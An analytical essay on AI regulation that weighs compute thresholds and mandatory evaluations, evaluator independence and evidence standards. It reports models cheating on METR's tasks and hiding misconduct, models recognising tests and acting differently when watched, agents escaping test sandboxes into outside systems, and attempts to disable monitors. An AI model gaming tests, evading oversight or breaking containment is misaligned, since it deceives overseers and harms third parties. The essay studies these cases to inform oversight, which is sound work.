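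Legislators have closed some of these gaps. New York's final law counts later fine-tuning and other material changes that a developer makes to its own model. An earlier version, which the governor signed in December 2025, also covered smaller models that a developer had trained on the output of a large one, if the compute cost more than $5 million (A&O Shearman, *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act*, 2026). The final version instead uses the 10²⁶ threshold, and these smaller models may fall well below it.

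In the EU, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model with 405 billion parameters, that is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the EU's threshold for a new model. According to the law firm Freshfields, if the company can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, it uses a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. A company that doesn't know the figure could therefore face a lower limit than one that does. The Commission chose a high limit so that businesses could adapt models freely, which is sensible for nearly all of them. But a modification that removes a model's safeguards may need very little compute.

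The hardest gap to close is that none of the thresholds in the table counts inference, the computation a model does each time somebody uses it. A model can try a problem many times and choose the best attempt, or work through a longer chain of reasoning. In Ansari's illustration, an ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers at once, but only 10²⁴ if it can think for longer.

The extra cost of inference tells us who would benefit most from this gap. Suppose that the larger model answers a difficult question with 10¹⁵ FLOP, while the smaller one needs a thousand times as much, 10¹⁸. The smaller model then takes less compute in total, training included, for up to

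(10²⁶ − 10²⁴) / (10¹⁸ − 10¹⁵) ≈ 10⁸ answers

A popular chatbot could give more than 100 million answers within days, so its developer has a strong reason to train the larger model, which crosses the threshold. A group planning one attack might need only a few hundred answers, each of which would take just under an hour on an A100 chip. The threshold therefore identifies mass-market products more reliably than models that would suffice for a few dangerous users.

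A government could regulate inference directly, for example by requiring companies that host models to keep records of heavy use. Ansari rates twenty such methods and finds that fifteen already have a basis in commercial technology. None is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, and they become much less effective once people can run a model on their own computers. Records of individual questions also intrude on users' privacy far more than a record of one training run.

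### Models caught unnecessarily

The EU's lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, covers some very small models. A model with a billion parameters reaches it when trained on 17 trillion tokens. PPC Land reports that the guidelines use eight models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters as examples, and that some of them are above the threshold. This is less of a problem than it could be, because the duties at that level are mainly paperwork and the guidelines allow exceptions for models that turn out to be narrow.

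Mistakes at 10²⁵ have more serious consequences. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold, and may argue in the same notice that the model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. A cautious developer will therefore start to comply before it has an answer, and a small one may train a slightly smaller model to avoid the trouble. Pistillo and Villalobos quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who warned that the threshold rewards developers for staying just below it without making their models safer. This is another example of Goodhart's law, although for a given training method the smaller model will be somewhat less capable.

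A ban above a certain level of compute would have much larger side effects. The strictest proposal in *How to Catch a GPU* forbids training above 10²⁴ FLOP, which would outlaw both models from the beginning of this section. It would also regulate training runs of 10²² FLOP or more and computing clusters equivalent to 16 or more H100 chips, a size many university departments could own. As algorithms improve, the ban and its monitoring would have to cover ever smaller computers to prevent the same abilities. Heim and Koessler's principle that stricter requirements call for a higher threshold counts against such a low ban. Its supporters would answer that they are trying to prevent a catastrophe, and that a filter that leads only to paperwork won't do so.

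### Three remedies

**Updating the line.** The Commission has the power to change its threshold without a new act of parliament, and the AI Act obliges it to do so when technology makes this necessary. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that regulators use capability tests to recalibrate the line. An agency could test models of many sizes every year and look for the smallest one with a dangerous ability. If that model took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and algorithms improve threefold a year, a line meant to last until the next review should be at

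4 × 10²⁴ / 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴

A legislature could also let the threshold adjust automatically, for example by keeping it at a tenth of the compute used to train the largest known model. This would save the agency work but make the law hard to plan for. A developer might start a training run above the threshold and finish below it because a competitor had trained a much larger model in the meantime. The threshold would also only rise as the largest models grew, so it would not help a government worried about misuse.

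**Testing as a second stage.** Capability tests let officials impose costly safeguards only where a model has shown a dangerous ability. They are worth no more than their validity, which is the subject of the next section. To find what the filter misses, a regulator could also test some models below the line. If it picked 60 at random and none had the dangerous ability, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all such models had it, because

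0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

If 1,000 models fall below the compute threshold, almost 50 of them could still be dangerous. It would be better to focus on the ones that perform surprisingly well for their size.

A government could instead require a company to manage risk across everything it builds. This duty would cover small models and models in internal use, and nobody would need to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. It suits the way developers work, since a company usually uses the same staff, security and internal rules for all its models. California and New York already do this in part with their safety frameworks.

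The government still has to choose which companies to cover. A revenue test is easy to apply, and New York adds up the revenue of affiliated companies so that they can't avoid the test by splitting. But revenue is a poor sign of danger. A large retailer with a harmless in-house model may earn far more than a laboratory with a dangerous one. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, which observers believed was training large models without earning revenue. New York's original bill would have covered it, because that bill applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training compute. The final law's revenue test exempts such a company from the fuller duties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* considers generic company-level thresholds "generally undesirable" in present conditions.

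Spending on compute seems the better test for companies because it tends to come before revenue and covers a developer that trains many models just below the compute threshold. It would still miss a small group that cheaply adapts a published model. The number of users is a useful second test for products that reach a large part of the population. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, applies its strictest duties above 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the Act, after OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly users for its search function (Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*). The user threshold applies however much compute a developer used, so it suits theories of harm through mass adoption better than any limit on training.

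### The verdict on each criterion

Compute thresholds do well on the criterion of observable and alterable variables. Training compute is measurable, developers know it in advance, and a government could check it through data centres. A threshold used as a filter is meant to change testing, security and reporting, so it doesn't require developers to change how much compute they use. A ban would limit training compute, and developers would then look for capability gains in better algorithms and in inference.

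Compute thresholds do badly on measurable effects. Officials can count how many models cross the threshold and how many developers prove that theirs are harmless, but these counts don't measure harm. Officials could in principle compare incidents involving models just above the threshold with incidents involving models just below it, since the two groups should differ in little except the legal duties that apply to them. But there are too few models near the threshold for this to work, and developers can choose which side theirs fall on.

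Compute thresholds are fairly reliable levers for finding large developers, but unreliable for finding every dangerous model. The EU's threshold carries clear duties and fines. The American thresholds are less secure. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, President Trump ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard. A successful challenge would remove even a well-drawn threshold.

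A compute threshold has limited side effects if crossing it triggers only a notice and a round of tests, but the side effects grow with every duty legislators add. A government can therefore reasonably use compute to decide which developers to question first. It has no good reason to treat a model below the threshold as safe, and a ban based on compute alone would need much better evidence of where the danger begins than anyone has produced.

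## Mandatory evaluations judged by the four criteria

A mandatory evaluation is a legally required test of a model's capabilities or behaviour. Such tests measure what regulators care about much more directly than training compute does. Officials who want to know whether a model can break into a computer network learn more by having it try than by counting the chips that trained it. But the result depends on many choices about how to run the test, and the people who make those choices often work for the company that wants to sell the model.

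### From a dangerous capability to a decision

Suppose officials worry that a model could carry out cyberattacks without human help. An evaluation then has six steps:

1. Name the capability. "Cyberattack" covers everything from guessing a password to shutting down a power station, so someone has to specify what counts.
2. Choose tasks that stand in for the real thing, such as breaking into an imitation network with known weaknesses.
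3. Draw out the model's best performance, which testers call elicitation. They give the model tools, time and repeated attempts, and switch off filters that would make it refuse.
4. Score the attempts.
5. Compare the score with a limit.
6. Act on the result, for instance by postponing the release or adding safeguards.

Elicitation matters more than an outsider might expect. OpenAI points out that performance also depends on the "harness", the software through which a model uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. An attacker may build a better harness than the tester did, or simply try more often. If a model succeeds at an attack once in a hundred attempts, a tester who makes 50 attempts will probably see no success at all, while an attacker who makes 1,000 is almost certain to get one:

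0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61, and 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99996

A success therefore proves that the model has the ability, but a failure never quite proves that it doesn't.

The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and, from January 2027, New York's RAISE Act require developers of the largest models to take these steps in some form, but the developers largely decide which tasks to use, how hard to try and where to set the limit.

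Hardly any law requires third-party evaluation of AI models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported in September that no law did, and that the AI Act only recommends it. Illinois is a partial exception, with annual audits from 2028. President Trump's order of 2 June tells agencies to develop a framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order states that this framework does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance. The White House Accord's promise of outside audits is also voluntary, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) noted in December.

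### What a test score measures

Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is said to measure. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) distinguish criteria, such as accuracy in arithmetic, which testers can measure directly, from constructs, such as intelligence, which they can't. They advise policymakers to ask what exactly a company claims, what it tested, and whether the test supports the claim.

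The main example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, of which experts with doctorates answer only 65% correctly. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It is weaker evidence of specialised scientific knowledge in general, because the set leaves out fields such as medicine and has no open-ended questions. It gives very little support to some developers' claim that their models reason like graduates.

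Officials concerned with weapons face a similar gap, because a model that can answer questions about viruses may not be able to help a beginner make one. In the table's hypothetical example, a regulator uses a multiple-choice virology test to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The table applies to this test the five kinds of validity that Salaudeen and colleagues consider most relevant.

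| Validity | Question | How the virology test could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | It leaves out buying materials and handling live cells |
| Criterion | Do its results agree with a validated standard? | Models with high scores help novices in a laboratory no more than models with low scores |
| Construct | Does it measure the intended property? | The model guesses the right answers from how the questions are worded |
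| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | Real users ask open questions for weeks |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the result? | The regulator treats a low score as proof of safety and drops other precautions |

A regulator can check for most of these failures, but the studies need funding. A laboratory trial like the one with 153 novices would provide a standard for checking whether the cheaper test works. Salaudeen and colleagues also propose an inexpensive requirement that developers state, before deploying a system in a critical field such as healthcare, which claims their tests are meant to support and why the tests are valid evidence for them.

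Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, applies the same kind of analysis to the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy assigned each model a safety level, partly on the basis of test results. Kasirzadeh treats the level as an estimate of something nobody can observe, the risk of catastrophe. Its validity depends on whether the levels reflect that risk, and its reliability on whether different evaluators would assign the same level. She identifies six problems:

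- Several models could cause a catastrophe together even if each is below the danger level alone.
- AI can contribute to a catastrophe indirectly, for example by setting off an arms race.
- The highest safety levels have no fixed definition.
- Nobody has rigorously justified the numbers of deaths or dollars that define a catastrophe.
- Red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, depends on the testers' skill and can't cover every possible use.
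- Developers need to be accountable for false negatives, meaning dangerous models that they place at too low a level.

Better tests would help with only some of these problems. No test of a model can settle how many deaths make a catastrophe, or show that releasing the model will start an arms race. Models acting together have become a much more practical problem since 2024, because companies now run many AI agents at once. Reuel told NPR that evaluations become less accurate as they move from a single model to a whole system and then to several agents, because each step adds sources of variation. A law that requires tests of one model at a time would miss dangers that arise only when models act together.

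Single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves in real use, according to a paper Anthropic published on 13 November 2026, which Kumari describes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The paper calls for tests that follow a conversation as it develops. A model may refuse a dangerous request at first and comply after the user has rephrased it several times, so a model that refuses 99% of such requests in single-prompt tests could still fail often in longer conversations.

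### Three results for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got results so far apart that it did not consider any of them a robust measurement. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that it completes half the time. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains, the model attempts over 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a whole day. The length refers to the time a person would need, and the model itself may finish much sooner. METR then fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

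probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. Its result therefore depended on how it scored those attempts. Suppose a law imposed special duties on any model with a time horizon above 24 hours:

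| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Best estimate against a 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable | Above |

The model would escape the duties under METR's usual method and face them under the other two. Both confidence intervals include 24 hours, so the law would also have to specify who bears the burden of proof. If officials had to show that a model was above the limit, they would use the lower ends of the intervals, 5 and 13 hours, and the model would pass in both cases. If the developer had to show that the model was below the limit, officials would use the upper ends, 40 and 11,400 hours, and the model would fail in both.

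How an evaluation should score cheating depends on the theory of risk. An official who wants to know how much honest work a model can do should count cheating as failure. But if the concern is loss of control, a model that gets around its instructions to reach a goal has demonstrated part of the danger, and it would be odd to lower its score for that. METR's usual method counts cheating as failure, so a legal limit based on it could penalise a developer for improving its model. If the developer trained the model to stop cheating and it then solved some of the same tasks honestly, its time horizon would rise, perhaps above 24 hours. A better rule would treat frequent cheating as a separate finding with its own consequences.

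Passing such a limit would also mean less than it seems to. If β were 1, a model with a horizon of 11.3 hours would still complete about a third of all 24-hour tasks:

1 / (1 + 24/11.3) ≈ 0.32

METR's tasks may also be too short to support a limit of 24 hours. METR could estimate only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Legislators would have to pay for longer tasks before they could enforce the limit, and each one takes a skilled person days to complete.

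METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, because other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Combining several kinds of evidence like this is sensible, but a court could not apply such reasoning as mechanically as it could apply a number.

Companies' own limits raise the same difficulty. METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Whether a rule set at 1.5 times took effect would therefore depend on the choice of method.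 METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Models that recognise tests

A test of behaviour is valid only if the model would behave the same way outside it. In September 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and OpenAI reported that the rate at which a model recognised tests rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental run. To see how this could affect a regulator, suppose that a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary situations but never when it recognises a test. Then

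measured misbehaviour = 10% × (1 − share of tests it recognises)

| Share of tests recognised | Measured misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8% |
| 20.6% | 7.9% |
| 95% | 0.5% |

An official who saw the rate fall from 9.8% to 7.9% might conclude that the model had become a fifth safer, although its behaviour outside the tests had not changed. If the model recognised 95% of tests, the results would be almost worthless. These figures also assume that researchers know how often the model recognises a test. Usually they can tell only when it mentions the test in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers.

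Evidence on later models is less precise. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about the test environment, but gave no rate. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, said in a statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, sees fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks to serve long-term goals. If he is right, tests of ability remain informative for now, because models have no long-term goal that would lead them to hide what they can do.

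METR was reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and its attempts to conceal misconduct, since this suggested that the company would also notice something worse. If a future model showed much less of this behaviour, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. The reassurance is limited, since catching clumsy concealment doesn't show that a company would catch skilful concealment. But METR is right that officials can't assume a clean result means a model is safe. To interpret one, evaluators need to know how the developer trained the model, and in particular whether it penalised suspicious reasoning and so taught the model to hide it. They can't learn this by testing a finished model from outside.

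### Four kinds of evaluator

Mandatory evaluations are a reliable lever only if the evaluator has enough access, has no reason to go easy on the developer, and can act on a bad result. No existing arrangement meets all three conditions.

| Evaluator | Access | Independence | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | Complete | None | Yes, if managers agree |
| Government institutes and agencies | Voluntary at the US federal level; the EU can demand it | From the company, less so from politics | In the EU |
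| Paid auditors | Whatever the contract or the law provides | Weaker if the company chooses and pays them | None of their own |
| Embedded evaluators | Wider than for other outsiders, within limits the company sets | Depends on funding and control over publication | None |

A developer's own staff can test a model throughout training and correct faults early, but they may be too easily satisfied. METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a survey of how staff used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and question framing. Outside readers would have had trouble discovering these problems on their own.

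Several countries have state institutes that test advanced models, but most of these institutes depend on developers' cooperation. A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November would make cooperation compulsory in the United States. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before its release, along with information about its training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace such reviews. But the bill lets a developer go ahead if the government misses the deadline, so if the agency lacked staff, models could be released before it finished reviewing them.

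Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with a much weaker power to stop releases. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review the largest developers and report imminent dangers within 72 hours. Only the department could try to block a model. It would have to persuade a federal judge that the danger was foreseeable and close, and could cost over $1 billion or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The department would find this very hard with evidence like METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol.

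Auditors and other outside testers who depend on a company for money or access have a reason to stay on good terms with it. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that developers have given METR access and free use of their models. METR has also acknowledged that its need to work with unreleased models encourages a cordial relationship with developers. OpenAI's communications and legal team reviewed METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, since OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information.

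Outside testers also get very little time. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five working days to examine the Astra model before release but received four. It tested less than it had planned. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies can almost dictate terms because they have all the bargaining power, and that only a legal mandate would change this.

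**Embedded evaluators.** In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outsiders work inside the company and publish their main findings without editorial control. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Faculty directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. In an open letter, evaluators argue against this kind of commercial tie.

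On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. Some will see source code, training data and versions of models still in training, which is far more than outside testers usually get but less than an employee gets. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees who are not on an approved list, and a critic told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects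 to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because it is voluntary, but insists that it falls short of Altman's promise.

Control over publication is just as contentious. In early October, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information. Such removals can still be extensive. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly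 Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check but argued that publishing the details would help other companies speed up as well. This concern is reasonable, but it applies only to publication, so a regulator with a duty of confidentiality could still read the full report.

Employees must also feel free to talk to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Whoever is right, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious, and a legal right to speak to evaluators would help.

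### Costs, delays and accidents during testing

For a large developer, waiting costs far more than testing. The developer in the earlier example loses €100 million in sales for each month of delay, enough to pay for more than 50 trials like the one with novices. Under Gottheimer's bill, the government would have to review a model again after each substantial modification. Four reviews a year could take between 120 and 240 days, and a company might respond by skipping some modifications, including ones that would improve safety. An agency could avoid much of this delay by reviewing small changes quickly and starting its tests while the developer is still training the model.

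Testing can also cause the harm it is supposed to prevent. To find out whether a model can attack computers, testers give it tools and a target, and they have to keep it from reaching any other computers. This containment failed at two companies in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the internet from supposedly sealed test environments and entered the real systems of outside organisations.

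METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Reuters reports that they had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of records only on the last visit. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but said the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had affected how they wrote and edited the report. An investigator with a legal right of entry would not have to worry about discouraging invitations.

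Both companies then promised embedded evaluators, and the White House Accord added a promise of outside audits. In October, OpenAI described how it tests its monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by AI agents to disable them. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating the industry, and California has sued OpenAI. The state alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

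A legal duty to test would increase the number of dangerous tests. If 20 models each went through three cybersecurity evaluations a year, and each evaluation had a 1% chance of an escape, the chance of at least one escape in a year would be

1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45%

A government that makes such tests compulsory should therefore also set rules for containing them, and might allow the riskiest ones only in a few secure facilities. Evaluators could share these facilities, so that no model has to go through the same dangerous test twice.

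### Why an imperfect test can still be worth requiring

Conrad Stosz, who works for Transluce and chairs an industry group of evaluators, told NPR that evaluation results are among the industry's best evidence about safety. He has an interest in saying so, but the alternatives are mostly training compute, forecasts and companies' assurances. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was inconclusive, but it still showed how often the model cheated, which nobody could have learned from its training compute.

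An invented example shows how much a mediocre test can achieve. Suppose that 5 out of 100 models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the others. It catches four dangerous models and misses one, which passes along with about 86 harmless ones. The probability that a model is dangerous falls from 5% before the test to

1 / 86.5 ≈ 1.2%

among those that pass. The price is nine or ten false alarms, which a second, more careful test could clear up.

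The danger is that people relax. Suppose that without any test, companies would take precautions with every model that halve the harm from dangerous ones. The five dangerous models would then do as much harm as 2.5 dangerous models without precautions. Now suppose that companies hold back every model that fails the test but drop the precautions for every model that passes. If *d* is the share of dangerous models that the test catches,

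harm with the test = 5 × (1 − d)

The harm falls from 2.5 to 1 when *d* is 80%, but rises to 3 when *d* is 40%, which is worse than having no test. If companies keep the precautions for models that pass, the harm is half as large at each value of *d*, so even a test with *d* at 40% reduces it from 2.5 to 1.5. A law can therefore prevent most of the damage from false assurance by keeping other duties in force after a pass. This counts against letting one good result free a developer from all further duties, which Heim and Koessler's defence of compute thresholds comes close to allowing.

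### How evaluations meet the criteria

Evaluations meet the criterion of observable and alterable variables when they reveal a problem. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task, officials have observed the ability, and the developer can retrain the model, filter its answers or restrict access to it. Officials learn much less when a test reveals no problem, especially about behaviour, because the model may have recognised that it was being tested.

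The effects of an evaluation requirement are hard to measure. Scores describe a model, and nobody has shown how much harm is prevented by requiring them. A regulator could at least record how often a required test led a company to postpone a release or add a safeguard. If 50 evaluations in a row changed nothing, the regulator would have reason to suspect that the requirement was a formality, though developers might also be fixing problems before the official test.

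Evaluations are currently unreliable levers, mainly because outside evaluators get access on the developer's terms and can't stop a release. Legislation could correct much of this by guaranteeing them access, a minimum testing period and the right to report everything to a regulator that can act on it. It would not make the tests more valid.

The side effects are acceptable if the law requires secure facilities for dangerous tests and keeps other precautions in place for models that pass. Under those conditions, a government has a good case for requiring outside evaluations now and for acting when evaluators find a dangerous ability. It has a much weaker case for a fixed numerical limit, such as the 24-hour limit, because the same model could be approved or restricted depending on how the evaluator scored its cheating.

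## How much knowledge to require before acting

Nobody has shown how much harm is prevented by compute thresholds, mandatory evaluations, or most other AI rules now in force. A government that insisted on meeting all four criteria in full would therefore pass hardly any AI laws, but it could justify almost anything if it ignored them all. How much officials need to know before acting depends partly on what they lose by waiting to learn more.

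### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or even harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which makes no policy recommendations.

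Within about a year, according to Bengio and colleagues, the coding tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew from under 10 minutes of a programmer's time to about half an hour. If a law takes two years to pass and this growth continues, agents will by then complete tasks nine times as long as when legislators began:

3² = 9

Some evidence won't appear however long a government waits, because developers keep to themselves much of what they know about their training data, what went wrong during training and how their models did in internal tests. They also have internal models that are more capable than the ones they sell.

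The British historian of science David Collingridge described an older form of the dilemma in 1980. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson summarises it as a conflict between knowledge and control. While a technology is new, nobody knows its harmful effects well enough to choose the right controls, because the technology is still changing and many effects appear only once people have built habits and businesses around it. By the time the effects are clear, so many people have a stake in the technology that they can obstruct controls. Parson gives the example of cars, which people started cleaning up only after putting millions of dirty ones on the road.

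Collingridge's version explains why late measures are often weak. AI already has both of the problems he described. Almost a billion people use general-purpose AI and companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in it, while its worst possible effects remain uncertain.

Uncertainty can also weaken control directly. Parson cites work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how many fish a fleet can safely catch. Political pressure favours the optimistic estimates, so fleets catch too many. An AI agency whose experts put the risk of catastrophe anywhere from 0.12% to 20% would probably come under similar pressure.

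### Requiring evidence before restricting

One answer is that governments should not impose costly restrictions until they have good evidence that the restrictions will reduce harm. Governor Gavin Newsom of California appealed to empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models, as Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell recount in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to keep to existing rules until they understand the marginal risk. Seventeen researchers, in an article that Casper and colleagues quote, would require strong evidence only for "highly committal" policies.

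The case for this answer is strongest when a restriction is expensive and hard to undo. The costs of such a restriction begin at once and fall on identifiable people, but its benefits may never appear. Kleiman, for instance, found the flaw in his case for more prisons only after the country had built many of them. Collingridge's point about vested interests applies to regulation too. Once a rule exists, the agency that enforces it, the auditors who are paid to check compliance and the large companies that can afford to comply all have reasons to keep it.

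This answer works badly for catastrophes, because, as Transformer points out, people hope never to have evidence of one. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had made nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it in 1986, and Casper and colleagues count those successes among the reasons why engineers neglected warnings. Nine successes prove very little. Even if each launch had a 28% chance of disaster, a shuttle would survive nine in a row about once in twenty times:

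0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05

Casper and colleagues also warn that companies have used demands for evidence to delay regulation. They ask readers to guess the source of three quotations that are hard to tell apart. One is from a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Another is from a 1990 paper by Fred Singer, who thought climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. The third is from a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing SB 1047.

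This resemblance doesn't show that the letter was wrong, since anyone who correctly believed the evidence was thin would write much the same thing. What the companies knew matters more. Fossil fuel companies misled the public about climate change even though their internal reports had anticipated severe harm. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". Before a government accepts a lack of evidence as a reason to wait, it should learn what the companies themselves have found.

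Casper and colleagues add that five of the seventeen researchers had ties to companies, including Meta, that their article did not list. The article was later updated to note that several authors had further affiliations. Those ties are a reason to read the argument closely, but they don't refute it. It is still a good argument against costly restrictions, though a much weaker one against a law that only requires companies to disclose what they know.

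### Regulating to produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Knowing little about a risk can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the rule would help people learn about the risk. Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals, none of which depends on a particular theory of AI risk.

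| Purpose | Goals |
|---|---|
| Public expertise | A government institute that studies AI risks |
| Records that developers must keep | Registration of frontier models; intended uses and basic facts; internal risk assessments; outside risk assessments; plans to reduce risks; monitoring after release; security measures; use of compute; shutdown procedures |
| Scrutiny of those records | Full access for authorities and an edited version for the public; power for courts to compare a developer's records with its rivals' |
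| Other sources of evidence | Labels on AI-generated content; protection for whistleblowers; incident reports |

Companies have a reason not to keep such records voluntarily. Lawyers advise them against writing down dangers because an opposing lawyer can use the document in court. A developer that investigates a risk carefully may be worse off in a lawsuit than one that never investigated it. If the law requires every developer to keep records, and courts can compare them, a developer will be more embarrassed by gaps in its records than by the dangers it wrote down.

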